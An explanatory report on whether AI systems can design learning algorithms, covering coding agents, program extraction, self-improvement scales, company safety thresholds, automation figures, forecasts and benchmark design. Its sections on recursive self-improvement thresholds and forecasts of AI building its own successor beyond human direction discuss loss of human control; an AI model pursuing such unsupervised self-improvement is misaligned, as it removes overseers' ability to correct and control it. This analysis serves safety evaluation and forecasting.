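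The backflip comes from a 2017 experiment in which people compared pairs of video clips of a simulated robot. About 900 comparisons were enough to train a model of what people wanted, and the robot then learned to flip by reinforcement learning. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, which produced a less elegant flip. Segerie and Gédéon say that written reward functions seemed bound to do worse than learned ones until Eureka, a later system in which a language model writes and revises reward functions. Eureka's functions outperformed those of human experts, but Segerie and Gédéon cite no result in which written code matched the backflip learned from people's comparisons.

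Eureka also replaces less of the learning than their proposal would. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?* that it automates the reward but still relies on reinforcement learning to produce the behaviour. The code specifies what counts as a good flip, and a network learns how to move. A good flip may also be easy to specify, since 900 comparisons, at one bit each at most, provide no more information than about 110 characters of text.

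The remaining precedents include the autopilot of the Moon landings, early face detectors, and Watson, the IBM system that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 after about 15 people worked on it for five years. The autopilot fits the argument well, but Watson and the face detectors fit it less well because they used machine learning. Watson learned how to weigh its evidence from past questions, and the best-known early face detector selected its visual features from labelled photographs. These systems are evidence that useful systems can work without deep networks, but not that they can work without learned numbers.

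### Extracting programs from trained networks

A network that has learned a task may contain a program that someone can recover. For example, after ten steps of training, the one-weight model multiplies its input by 1.996, and anyone who inspected the weight would guess that the intended rule was "multiply by 2". That rule is shorter than the training procedure and more accurate than the network.

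Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the AI black box*, automated this for recurrent networks, which read their input one item at a time and carry a list of numbers, the hidden state, from each item to the next. Their method, MIPS, first translates the hidden states into integers, which turns the network into a table that gives the next state for every combination of state and input. It then searches for a short formula that reproduces the table and writes the formula as Python code. A network that adds two binary numbers, for example, needs only two states, for whether there is a 1 to carry. With digits a and b and carry c, the formulas are

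- output digit = 1 if a + b + c is odd, otherwise 0
- new carry = 1 if a + b + c is at least 2, otherwise 0

MIPS found a working program for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks, while GPT-4 wrote one for 30. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 failed, so the two methods together solved 43. MIPS doesn't use any human-written code, so gradient descent must have found those 13 algorithms from examples alone.

Transformers are harder to convert, because attention lets every item affect every other. One solution is to restrict the network before training it. In *Learning Transformer Programs*, Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023) trained modified transformers by gradient descent and converted them automatically into Python. The programs performed about as well as standard transformers of similar size, and ordinary debugging tools could trace their errors. *Weights to Code* (2026) likewise extracts readable programs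 from a specially built "Discrete Transformer".

*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) works with more ordinary networks, small models in the style of GPT-2. It turns their weights into programs in a language similar to RASP, the reverse of what the Tracr compiler does. The programs are often short and readable, but the paper claims this only for small models that learned formal problems and could handle inputs longer than those in their training. A short program is most likely to exist in these cases. No one has extracted a comparable program from a large language model.

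Extraction also can't replace conventional training, because it starts from a trained network. Extracted code could still contribute to the gradual dismantling of GPT-5 that Segerie and Gédéon imagine. They cite researchers who found chess concepts in AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing network, and taught them to grandmasters, although somebody would have to turn those concepts into code.

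### Coding agents in place of trained controllers

Since 2025, researchers have tested the central step of the proposal more directly by having coding agents write programs for tasks usually given to trained networks. In *Learning Game-Playing Agents with Generative Code Optimization*, Kuang, Rong and colleagues (2025) had language models refine Python programs that play Atari games. The programs were competitive with deep reinforcement learning and needed much less gameplay.

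In *Learning Beyond Gradients*, Weng (2026) used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, running GPT-5.4, to write a program that plays Breakout, a game where a paddle bounces a ball at a wall of bricks. The program predicted where the ball would come down. It scored 387, then stopped scoring because the ball had settled into a loop that hit no more bricks. Codex found the loop in a recording and added a rule that shifts the paddle's aim after a long spell without points, which raised the score to 507. A correction for fast, low balls raised it to 839, and small late-game adjustments raised it to 864, the maximum.

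For a simulated four-legged robot, Codex began with a rhythmic gait that scored about 2,300, then raised the score to about 3,160 by tuning the gait. The score passed 6,000 only after the program began to plan a few moves ahead in its own copy of the simulator. A score above 6,000 is in the usual range for deep reinforcement learning, but nearly half of it depended on an exact model of the physics, which a real robot wouldn't have.

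Weng also ran 342 unattended searches across 57 Atari games. After nearly 10 million steps of play, the programs that played from screen images had a median score of 0.81 on a scale where a human scores 1, compared with 0.88 and 0.92 for two versions of a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. One of the worst failures was in Montezuma's Revenge, which requires long sequences of actions and gives few rewards. The best program there mostly replayed a fixed route of 86 manoeuvres, which is close to memorisation.

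Agents have since done well on less familiar problems. In *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents*, Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem (2026) had agents write controllers for simulated fluids without neural networks. Given the same amount of simulation, the programs matched or beat the best trained controller on 10 of 13 tasks.

Zhang and colleagues gave this kind of test to agents running GPT-6 Astra, the most capable agents to face one, so their experiments partly check the 2024 list of things GPT-6 might code. The agents could read the source code of each game or simulator. Their programs beat standard reinforcement learning on 15 of the 16 tasks that allowed practice, usually after far less practice. In one maze task, the program reached the target after 1,789 steps, compared with 400,000 for the better of two trained methods. Access to the source code helped on eight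 tasks, made no difference on five and coincided with slightly lower scores on three, so reading the rules was not the main reason the agents succeeded.

When the agents had only recorded data and the source code, without any practice, the results split sharply by type of task. The figures are average scores on a scale where 100 represents an expert:

| Task | Agent's program | Best trained method |
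|---|---|---|
| Steering a point through a maze | 176.9 | 62.0 |
| Walking a four-legged robot through a maze | 71.7 | 63.0 |
| Kitchen chores with a robot arm | 90.2 | 54.4 |
| Running and hopping | 59.9 | 80.6 |
| Handling objects with a robot hand | 17.4 | 34.8 |

The programs won on tasks that break down into describable steps and lost on tasks that need fine, continuous adjustment. Some of them were not strictly plain code. For one running task, the agent fitted a statistical model, kernel ridge regression, to recorded movements. This used no neural network or gradient descent, but the model's parameters came from data, much as a network's weights do.

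The programs could also be brittle. One program won 85 per cent of battles in which eight units fought nine. After the agent revised it once without testing, it won 94 per cent of battles of ten against eleven, but a revised version won none of the battles of 27 against 30.

*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared agents with human programmers rather than with trained networks. The agents entered 12 games from a university competition against 1,920 archived programs. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, ranked first in five of the six games with the shortest rules but in only one of the six with the longest. No agent ranked first in the other six games. But the length of a game's rules is generally a poor guide to its difficulty. Go has shorter rules than any of the 12 by the same measure, yet for decades hand-written programs could not match the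 best human players.

In robotics, *Make Code as Policy Great Again* (2026) describes agents that write and revise the code for each movement, while a large trained model still interprets the scene and chooses which piece of code to run. The robot therefore still relies on a neural network to deal with an unfamiliar kitchen or an ambiguous request.

### From games to language and general knowledge

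As with hand-written weights, the tasks that coding agents have taken over can mostly be specified briefly, and they come with a score that shows whether a change helped. Recognising photographs has a score but no short specification. Weng, who is enthusiastic about the method, says he can't imagine an agent solving ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs, in pure Python without a neural network. He expects networks to handle perception while code handles rules, memory and recovery from mistakes.

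Language seems harder still. In BabyAI, one of Zhang and colleagues' tests, the programs followed written instructions and succeeded every time without any demonstrations, while the best trained method succeeded 65 per cent of the time. But BabyAI's instructions come from a small artificial language in which every word has a fixed meaning and refers to a few kinds of object, so an agent can write down the whole language, which nobody can do for English.

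Size alone may not rule out a plain-code language model. The largest version of GPT-2 has 1.5 billion weights. If each held one useful bit, a program would need about 190 million characters, or roughly 5 million lines, to hold the same information. That is a twentieth of the figure Segerie and Gédéon give for macOS. But such a program might be impossible to read. A few clear lines of code can predict text, though badly, using an enormous table of how often each word follows others. All the knowledge is in the table, which comes from data and is no easier to review than a network's weights. A better program might replace parts of the table with grammar and explicit facts, but it is unknown how much of GPT-2's ability could be reproduced this way.

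Segerie and Gédéon argue that their plan fits the "bitter lesson", the computer scientist Richard Sutton's name for the pattern that more computation usually beats human insight. Critics who see the plan as a return to the hand-written AI of earlier decades often cite this lesson against it. Segerie and Gédéon reply that the lesson favours computation and search, not deep learning as such, and that their method would use computation and search on a large scale. The results in games and control support them, since agents wrote, tested and revised these programs far faster than people could have. But they also say that capable systems will probably need some deep learning for now, and their nearer goal is a collection of narrow services, such as a household robot that can't learn.

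A commenter suggested replacing a TinyStories model with readable code as a direct test. These models are very small networks that write simple children's stories. The task is modest for a language model, but it requires grammar, everyday knowledge and a coherent plot, and no one has a complete specification for any of these. None of the coding agents described here has replaced even a model this small.

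## Where the threshold has been placed and when it is expected

Segerie and Gédéon's "liberation speed" puts the important threshold at the first model that could write a stronger model as code. Few other writers put it there. Some place it where a system can do a particular job, such as inventing an update rule. Others measure how much people still have to decide, or how much faster AI research goes with the system than without it. The same system can pass the threshold on one of these measures and fall short on another.

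### One system, three verdicts

A hypothetical system works for a single AI company. Once a month, researchers give it the company's training program, tell it to improve the update rule, and allow it 500 small training runs. Most months it returns a rule that nobody has published, and models trained with the new rule reach the same quality with 3 per cent less computation.

The system's rules are new and useful, so it has crossed the algorithm-design threshold in terms of capability. It still needs too much direction to meet a threshold based on autonomy, because people chose the update rule as the thing to improve, set the budget, and decide each month whether to adopt the result.

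The verdict on speed depends on the company. If a fraction f of the time in a research project goes on work that the system does s times as fast, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Suppose that designing update rules takes 10 per cent of the time and the system makes that part almost instantaneous. The project then goes about 1.11 times as fast, which few people would call a transformation. At a company where the same work takes half the time, the same system would double the pace. (The formula ignores any further gain from using the better rules.)

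The assessment of how much direction the system needs can also change while the system stays the same. If the researchers replaced their monthly request with a standing instruction to make training cheaper, and let the system adopt whatever passed its own tests, it would need much less direction.

A coding assistant that has never designed a learning algorithm could get the opposite results. If it wrote code and ran experiments ten times as fast as people, and that work had taken 60 per cent of researchers' time, research would go about 2.2 times as fast.

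### Hall's universal level of learning

The most demanding threshold defined by ability comes from *Self-improving AI* (2007), in which John Storrs Hall asked whether learning has a counterpart to universality in computing. A universal computer can run any program that any other computer can run, given enough time and memory. By analogy, Hall calls a learning system universal if it can improve itself without limit.

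Hall distinguishes universality from two similar abilities. The first is the ability to build an equally intelligent machine. If people can do this, their machine could presumably do it too, but the chain might continue forever at the same level of intelligence. The second is speed. Hall calculated that ten years after the first human-level AI, the same software would run 1,000 times as fast on hardware of the same cost. It could read a book in a second and take a college course in ten minutes, but there might still be ideas it could never grasp.

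Three arguments persuade sceptics that no universal learner exists. The first is that every known animal has a limit to what it can learn, and chimpanzees will never build even a chimpanzee-level AI, however long they try. The second is that the self-improving programs written over half a century stalled, including Eurisko, which Hall thought came among the closest to succeeding. The third concerns inductive bias, the assumptions that let a learner generalise from limited data. Stronger assumptions make learning faster but restrict what the learner can learn, so any learner fast enough to be useful should be limited.

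On the other side, Hall points to Ray Solomonoff's mathematical method of prediction, which can find any regularity in any string of symbols. No computer can carry it out exactly, but nothing obvious prevents ever better approximations. Evolution also continued past single-celled life, although the reasoning that explains Eurisko's failure implies that it should have stalled there.

Hall finds an argument from science most compelling. Each scientist has a limited memory and lifespan, and many become set in their ways. The scientific community seems to have no such limit, because when one set of assumptions fails, somebody eventually tries another. Hall infers that if people can build one human-level AI, they can build a community of them that works as the scientific community does. He suspects that an average human mind falls just short of universality, so he expects unlimited self-improvement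 to need many AIs at the level of research scientists. He therefore expected any takeoff to be slower than others feared.

Science is good evidence that a group can learn things its members could not have learned alone, but weaker evidence that there is no limit to what a group can learn, since a few centuries of progress may not have been enough to reach one. Science, like the rest of human culture, is also only weakly self-improving in Yudkowsky's terms.

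Part of Hall's case for a slow takeoff has weakened. He predicted that early human-level AIs would be secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers, but programming was among the first professional skills that language models acquired. A company can also easily assemble a community by running thousands of copies of one model. But Hall's answer to the problem of inductive bias relied on scientists having different biases, and thousands of copies of the same model may share a blind spot that a few dozen researchers who disagree with each other would not.

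The algorithm-design threshold is much lower than Hall's, which requires improvement that never stops. A system could invent three useful learning algorithms, then no more, and still have crossed the algorithm-design threshold. This threshold is also easier to observe than Hall's, because no finite record can prove that a system will keep improving forever.

### Scales of self-improvement

Recent writers have mostly replaced the single threshold with a scale, partly because "self-improvement" now covers very different things. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, lists models that revise their own answers, models that train on data they generated, agents that rewrite their own code, and systems that conduct AI research. It sorts systems by what they improve and, separately, by how far the improvement loop runs without people.

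The scale that attracted the most attention has five levels and comes from *The Last AI Built by Humans*, a September 2026 preprint by Yi Duan, Ying Liu and colleagues. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people lead development at the lower levels. At the higher levels, the system increasingly identifies its own weaknesses and decides how to deal with them, and eventually it improves the way it improves itself.

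A new learning algorithm's place on such a scale depends on who identified the need for it and how it is used. The imagined system that improves update rules on request is making an improvement that people chose. The same invention would rank higher if the system had noticed for itself that the update rule was limiting its model, and highest if it then used the new rule to train the model that does the inventing.

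Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AIs generating better and better AIs by themselves is "nonsense". He pointed out that evolutionary computation and reinforcement learning have refined systems through feedback for decades. In his view, recursive self-improvement would require a system to improve its own training and hardware and to test itself exhaustively in the real world. That standard is reasonable for a process meant to continue indefinitely, but it is too strict for algorithm design, because a better update rule can run on the chips a company already has.

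Kayla Blomquist, an AI researcher at Oxford, objected instead that there may never be an obvious last model built by humans, since the preprint describes a gradual handover of responsibility. Duan and colleagues accept that the process would be pointless if developing and testing each successor cost more than the successor was worth.

Two scales from robotics are more specific about what has to change. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) separates improvements in a robot's abilities from changes to the mechanism that improves them. A new objective, update rule, curriculum or criterion for selecting results counts as a change to the mechanism if the system keeps it for later rounds. Running the existing mechanism doesn't count. The update rule and the objective are both parts of a learning algorithm, so this comes close to treating algorithm design as a separate level. But a revised curriculum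 also counts, and that may be only tuning.

The distinction also depends on what counts as part of the system, since POISE rewrote another model's training procedure but not its own search method.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) sets out four levels of evidence instead of levels of ability:

| Level | What the evidence must show |
|---|---|
| L0 | The system adapts within one task, and the gain disappears when the task resets |
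| L1 | The system keeps the gain and does better in later, independent attempts |
| L2 | The system revises part of its own improvement process, and the revision governs later updates |
| L3 | The revised process produces larger gains than before, from the same starting points and with the same resources |

An experiment in *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on robot skills, illustrates the difference between L1 and L2. A coding agent wrote programs that made a simulated robot stack three bowls, and improved them over several rounds. On 45 bowl arrangements the agent had never seen, revised programs succeeded on an average of 8.7 more arrangements per round than programs written from scratch. Detailed feedback from test runs added only 1.5 more. With three repetitions, neither difference was statistically significant. The agent kept its gains, which fits L1. It did not reach L2, because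 the researchers had fixed the maximum number of rounds, the feedback and the rule for choosing the best version.

The four levels do not measure human involvement, which the paper records separately. A system could therefore reach L3 with people helping at every step, and a fully autonomous system could remain at L0. The published evidence on algorithm design is limited by this standard, because an agent that produces a good learning algorithm has not necessarily produced a better designer of learning algorithms.

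### How much people still decide

Scales of autonomy measure only who directs the work, regardless of its quality. The most relevant one for learning algorithms is in *ZGCM-1* (2026), which describes the building of an open model for mathematics and search. The paper rates how independently AI worked on 11 kinds of task during the project, from L1 to L5. At L4, the AI works alone toward objectives that people have set. At L5, it also chooses the objectives and coordinates work across the stages of research.

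The team rated two tasks at L4: running and monitoring experiments, and the engineering needed to deploy the model. It rated seven others at L3. It rated the design of learning algorithms and the design of architectures at L2, its lowest rating for any task, and no contributor rated either above L3. Only one of the 99 individual ratings was L5.

These ratings are one team's judgement of one project, not a test of what agents could do with more freedom. Still, they help clarify what "without human direction" means. L4 is enough for the algorithm-design threshold if a person may choose the goal, but L5 is needed if choosing the goal counts as direction. In that team's experience, AI was two levels short of L4.

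A researcher named Yang would set the standard higher still. He told Der Spiegel (2026) that a truly self-learning system would need only one instruction, to develop a superintelligence, and would break that goal into smaller tasks by itself. He does not regard current practice as genuine self-improvement, because people still decide which part of the code the AI should improve and AI is not yet good enough at judging its own results.

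Very little human labour may be enough to keep a system below a threshold of autonomy. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models a whole research organisation rather than a single AI agent, and notes that AI's contributions can feed efficiently into later research while people remain heavily involved, as long as people evaluate and adopt those contributions quickly. A company that required human approval of every new algorithm might therefore never cross the threshold, even if each approval took five minutes and its research had sped up enormously.

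### The lines in company safety frameworks

Developers wrote their thresholds to decide when a model needs more protection, so they had reason to care about how fast AI might progress. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from 2023, warned in general terms that a capable enough model "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements", as quoted in Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*. The resulting burst of progress, it said, could be too fast for people to anticipate and react to.

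By 2025 the three leading developers had more definite lines:

- **OpenAI** set its "High" level at a model that helps every one of its researchers as much as a very good mid-career research engineer would, compared with how they worked in 2024. Its "Critical" level was fully automated AI research. Either an agent better than human research scientists would count, or a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. High called for stronger security, and Critical for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified adequate safeguards.
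- **Anthropic** set its first level at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely, and its second at a dramatic acceleration in the rate of progress. The first required tighter security and a written case that the company had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. The second required stronger security again.
- **Google DeepMind** set one level at a model that had substantially accelerated AI progress beyond its historical rate. The other was a model that could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at comparable cost. Both called for stronger protection against theft of the model's weights.

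In their 2025 wording, none of the three companies' documents set a threshold specifically for the design of learning algorithms. Their thresholds were based on the overall pace of research or on the replacement of a whole job or team. Companies revise these documents, so the rules that apply in late 2026 may differ.

There are sensible reasons to base thresholds on the pace of progress. A company can compare this year's progress with 2024's without deciding whether an update rule counts as new, and it fears rapid change whatever the cause. But a measure of pace would reveal a dangerous ability only after the company had used it widely. The hypothetical system that designs update rules would cross none of these thresholds at a company where such work takes 10 per cent of the time, although one of its inventions might later matter a great deal.

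The size of the speed-up is equally uncertain. Transformer cites research, based on interviews with AI researchers, that put the possible acceleration from automated research at between two and twenty times.

### What the developers have measured

The companies now publish figures on their own automation, but outsiders have little means of checking them. On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

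By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. At the prices OpenAI charges customers, the median researcher used more than $600 of computing on agents each day, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. The number of experiments per active experimenter was the highest since the company began counting in January 2025, although the available computing power had also grown.

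An agent-workday is eight hours of running time, which may produce far more or far less than a person's day, so the ratio of 3.1 doesn't mean that research goes three or four times as fast. OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind such figures because the tasks that are hard to automate become the bottleneck.

Between January and July, people had to intervene at least once in over half of the agents' successes on tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. Very little of the text that agents produced was high-level planning. People still set the priorities, chose which ideas to pursue, and decided whether to scale a system up. An AI intern that works under human direction has by definition not crossed the algorithm-design threshold, however good its ideas are.

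Anthropic's best-known figure is that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) explains that Claude leads a task when it can complete most of it from start to finish after a general instruction, while people supervise. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. Tasks also vary in difficulty, so leading a quarter of them does not mean handling a quarter of the difficulty. The figure could rise steeply through engineering and experiments while people still designed every learning algorithm.

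Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company adopted in May 2026. Engineers were adding eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the newest model as they would have without AI.

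In one regular test, Claude has to make the code that trains a small model run as fast as possible. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to reach 4 times. The result is impressive and the task is close to learning, but the code must still pass the same correctness checks. Much of this work probably belongs at the lowest of Yudkowsky's stages of understanding code.

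Another experiment came closer to designing a learning algorithm. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open problem of whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one well enough to bring out the stronger model's abilities. Success meant closing the gap between the weak model's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. People still chose the problem and wrote the scoring rule, and the result did not transfer cleanly to models of the size Anthropic sells.

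Anthropic also examined 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked Claude what it would have done next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred the model's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, up from 51 per cent for the best model of the previous November. Because the researcher had gone wrong in every case, these results don't show that Claude has better judgement than researchers in general, and the trend is more informative than the level. Anthropic acknowledges that large gaps remain in Claude's ability to choose which goals to pursue.

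How much those gaps matter depends on how AI advances. Anthropic argues that paradigm-shifting ideas such as the transformer arrive years apart, and that most progress in between comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, AI could speed up research a great deal without good judgement about what to study. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Los Angeles Times that attempts to have models train and improve new systems had so far produced minor improvements but no big creative leaps. If both are right, a company might pass a threshold based on research speed well before its models could invent a new paradigm.

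### Forecasts and the events they count

Forecasts of self-improving AI are hard to compare because they concern different events.

| Source | Event | Date | What people would still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack Clark, co-founder of Anthropic | An AI system is capable of creating its own successor | 60 per cent likely by the end of 2028 | Nothing, in building the successor |
| OpenAI | An automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 | Supervise |
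| Anthropic | AI systems can do tasks that take a person weeks | 2027, if the trend holds | Choose the tasks |

Clark's forecast, reported in Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?*, sets the highest threshold for autonomy. The article lists what this would involve besides theory and code: building the systems that scale up a small model, finding new sources of data, and checking that the finished model won't cause harm. Some of this work, such as negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised, may be hard to automate for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. AI could therefore reach the algorithm-design threshold well before the event Clark forecasts.

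The design of a new learning algorithm could also come after the event Clark describes. A system might build its successor entirely alone by running the existing algorithm with more data and computing power, which would satisfy Clark's description without any new algorithm. A forecast of 60 per cent for one event therefore can't serve as a forecast for the other.

OpenAI's target is ambiguous about autonomy, the point that matters most. OpenAI says the planned researcher would work under human supervision to advance deep learning, the training of large neural networks. Fortune (2026) describes it as a system that could set its own research questions. These descriptions can both be true, since a supervised employee may choose what to study, but a system that sets its own questions would meet a much stricter standard of autonomy than the intern did. The March 2028 date is a goal and doesn't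 indicate how likely OpenAI is to meet it. OpenAI judged, by its own definition and measurements, that it had met its previous goal on time, which is some reason to take the next one seriously.

The third forecast extends the trend in the length of task that AI can complete reliably, measured by how long the task takes a person. According to Anthropic, this length has been doubling about every four months. Claude models managed tasks of about four minutes in March 2024, an hour and a half a year later, and 12 hours a year after that. Three more doublings would give 96 hours by the spring of 2027, or nearly two and a half working weeks. However, these are software tasks with a definite goal, so length may be a poor guide to the ability to invent a learning algorithm, where the hard part is often knowing what to try.

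People disagree about dates partly because they define the terms differently. The Los Angeles Times found that some companies count any contribution by AI to the next model as recursive self-improvement, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. By the first definition, it is already happening. Thickstun noted that researchers have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next.

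Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, told the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026) that people who offer a firm timetable strike him as "deluded or selling something". He also observed that some of the boldest expectations of 10 or 15 years ago have come true, and that many leaders of AI companies believe they are close. Those leaders see unpublished results, so their opinions carry some weight, but their companies also benefit when investors believe them. Forecasters can also be wrong without a financial motive, as Good was when he guessed 1978.

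Zittrain traces the deeper disagreement to different views of what current systems can do. Some think language models mainly match patterns in earlier work and can't make the conceptual leaps that improvement would require if faster and larger versions of existing designs aren't enough. Others think the models have absorbed so many human ideas that they can rapidly build and test systems unlike themselves.

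The evidence from algorithm design is mixed. The Hindustan Times article remarks that designing algorithms seemed one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve began doing it, whereas the *ZGCM-1* team ranked it among the tasks where AI worked least independently. AlphaEvolve showed that a model could write useful new algorithms once people had chosen the functions to rewrite and the score to improve. The team's ratings concern how often people could leave such choices to the AI. A forecast of when AI will reach the algorithm-design threshold would need to specify how many of those choices people may still make, and none of these forecasts does so.

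## How to test whether a system can design learning algorithms

Test designers have to decide what the system receives, what it may change and what counts as success. A careless choice on any of these can let a system score well without designing a learning algorithm.

### A task that rewards better learning

Claude's rise from a 3-fold to a 52-fold speed-up in Anthropic's training-code test doesn't show that it can design learning algorithms, because training code can get faster without any change to the learning algorithm. If the one-weight model had a million data points instead of three, a simple program would go through all of them at every step to calculate the slope. A faster program would add up x² and xy once and calculate every slope from those two totals. Over 1,000 steps, it would read the data once instead of 1,000 times, so it could run hundreds of times faster. But w would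 take the same value at every step in both programs, so the learning algorithm would be the same.

Evaluators can check whether an agent has changed the learning algorithm or only made the code faster by running the old and new code from the same starting weights, on the same data in the same order. If the weights match after every step, apart from rounding, the agent has only made the code faster. If they differ, the agent has changed the algorithm or made a mistake, and the evaluators can compare the error each version reaches with the same data and computing power.

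Anthropic warns that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and cautions against reading it as a real-world training speed-up. Better use of the chip could make the code up to 50 times as fast if it starts out using 2 per cent of the chip's capacity, but only up to twice as fast if it starts out using half. Comparing models is more informative because they all take the same test.

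*MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) has 140 tasks in 12 areas of machine learning that are much closer to algorithm design. In each task, an agent tries to improve one component, such as an update rule, a training objective or part of an architecture, while the rest of the code stays locked. The editable part must be large enough to fit a new method but small enough that the agent can't raise its score by changing something else. Lyu and colleagues made it just large enough to express every established strong method for the problem, and accepted a task only if those methods reproduced their published performance within that space. When they let agents edit more of the code, the agents often made irrelevant changes and did worse.

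Because people choose the component in this design, a good score on *MLS-Bench* would be evidence that an agent can invent learning algorithms, but not that it can do so without human direction.

### Baselines for the algorithm and for the agent

Each *MLS-Bench* task includes at least three human methods, and the agent can read their code. On each measure, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 50. Where the measure has a maximum, such as 100 per cent accuracy, the formula for a result x is

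score = 100 × ((x − worst) / (maximum − worst))^γ

with γ chosen so that the best human method gets 50. If the human methods classify between 70 and 80 per cent of pictures correctly, γ is about 0.63, and an agent that reaches 85 per cent scores 65.

Every task also has at least three settings, such as different datasets, and the agent's score for the task is the geometric mean of its scores in those settings. One low score therefore reduces the result more than it would reduce an ordinary average. An agent that scores 60, 60 and 10 gets 33 instead of 43. The best human methods average less than 50 overall, because different methods are best on different measures.

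These are the scores after up to three test runs per task:

| Area | Best human methods | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation and theory | 41.3 | 50.1 | 42.9 | 45.4 |
| Deep learning | 41.3 | 38.5 | 44.8 | 31.6 |
| Language models | 43.7 | 35.0 | 43.8 | 34.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | 35.2 | 28.2 | 26.9 | 12.4 |
| All 12 areas | 42.6 | 36.0 | 34.9 | 27.8 |

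Lyu and colleagues conclude that current agents are far from reliably surpassing human methods, and the overall averages support this. However, all three agents beat the human score in optimisation and theory. That area includes update rules but also other problems, such as searches over settings, so the scores don't show how many of the wins came from new learning rules. Experts who assessed the submissions found that the agents mostly recombined parts of the human methods they had been shown. The agents rarely added new components, and when they did, they usually didn't explain why those components should help. Agents running Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra are newer than those tested and may do better.

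In a fair comparison, the human-designed method gets as much tuning as the new one. If an agent tries 700 variants and the human-designed method runs once with its default settings, the agent's method may win through tuning alone. Testers can give the human-designed method the same number of runs to find good settings. They can also remove the agent's new component but keep its settings, and if the improvement remains, it came from the settings.

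Evaluators also need a baseline for the agent's working method. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) describes an agent that had to work in a loop of stating a hypothesis, predicting a result, running the test and reconciling the result with the prediction. The agent wrote a program to find short DNA patterns where proteins bind, which scored 0.842 on a common measure of accuracy, compared with 0.803 for the standard tool. Smith then tested ten versions of the loop against blind sampling, in which the same language model repeatedly wrote a program from the same prompt without seeing its earlier attempts. Seven versions failed to beat blind sampling. The full version scored below it while processing seven to eight times as much text.

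Smith, an independent researcher, infers that such agents sample, select and remix what training put in their weights rather than reason beyond it. This goes further than the evidence, because the best version was a minimal loop that received the problem, the interface and its own last attempt, so some feedback may have helped. The experiment also covered only one problem, where testing a program took few resources. Blind sampling would be far less practical if every sample required training a language model. The comparison is still useful, because without it Smith would have credited the scientific method with a success that repeated sampling could have produced.

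A system crosses the algorithm-design threshold if it regularly produces useful new learning algorithms and can tell which ones they are, whether it finds them by reasoning or by blind sampling.

### Comparing designs as well as scores

An agent can beat the best human score with a method that contains nothing new. In *When AI Designs AI*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore compared designs as well as results. They gave six agents six tasks, including telling bird species apart, recognising emotions in text and forecasting time series. Each agent tried each task with and without a prepared set of human papers and code, for 72 attempts in total. In each attempt, the agent had 24 hours on one V100, an older data-centre chip, and could submit up to ten solutions.

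To measure novelty, Yang and colleagues collected 327 reference entries for human methods and divided each task's methods into modules, such as the architecture or the loss function. They described every method by its choice for each module. The distance between two methods is the number of modules where they differ. Language models proposed the modules, and human experts corrected them.

Ten of the 72 attempts matched or beat the best human result, but eight of those ten were on the emotion task, and three of the six tasks had no successes. Of all the agents' solutions, 45.3 per cent had the same design as a human method, and another 28.4 per cent differed from the nearest human method in only one module. The best solution in each of the ten successful attempts combined the predictions of several models, a well-known technique called an ensemble.

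Yang and colleagues also report that 96.8 per cent of solutions fell within the "human-derived" design spaces. This is weak evidence that the agents invented little, because the definition is broad. If an agent used a loss function that no human method had used, the researchers added it to the list for that module and counted the solution as inside the space. Even a radically new update rule could count as inside if the space had a module for update rules. Better evidence is that 95.3 per cent of the choices in these solutions already appeared in the human methods. Comparing this with the same figure for newly published human methods would make it more informative, since people also recombine known parts.

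The choice of human comparison can reverse a result. In Anthropic's test of moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, Claude usually beat the researcher. In a control test of 127 moments when the researcher's next move was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. A test of algorithm design would have the same problem if it compared an agent with a weak or outdated human method.

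### Giving agents an open research question

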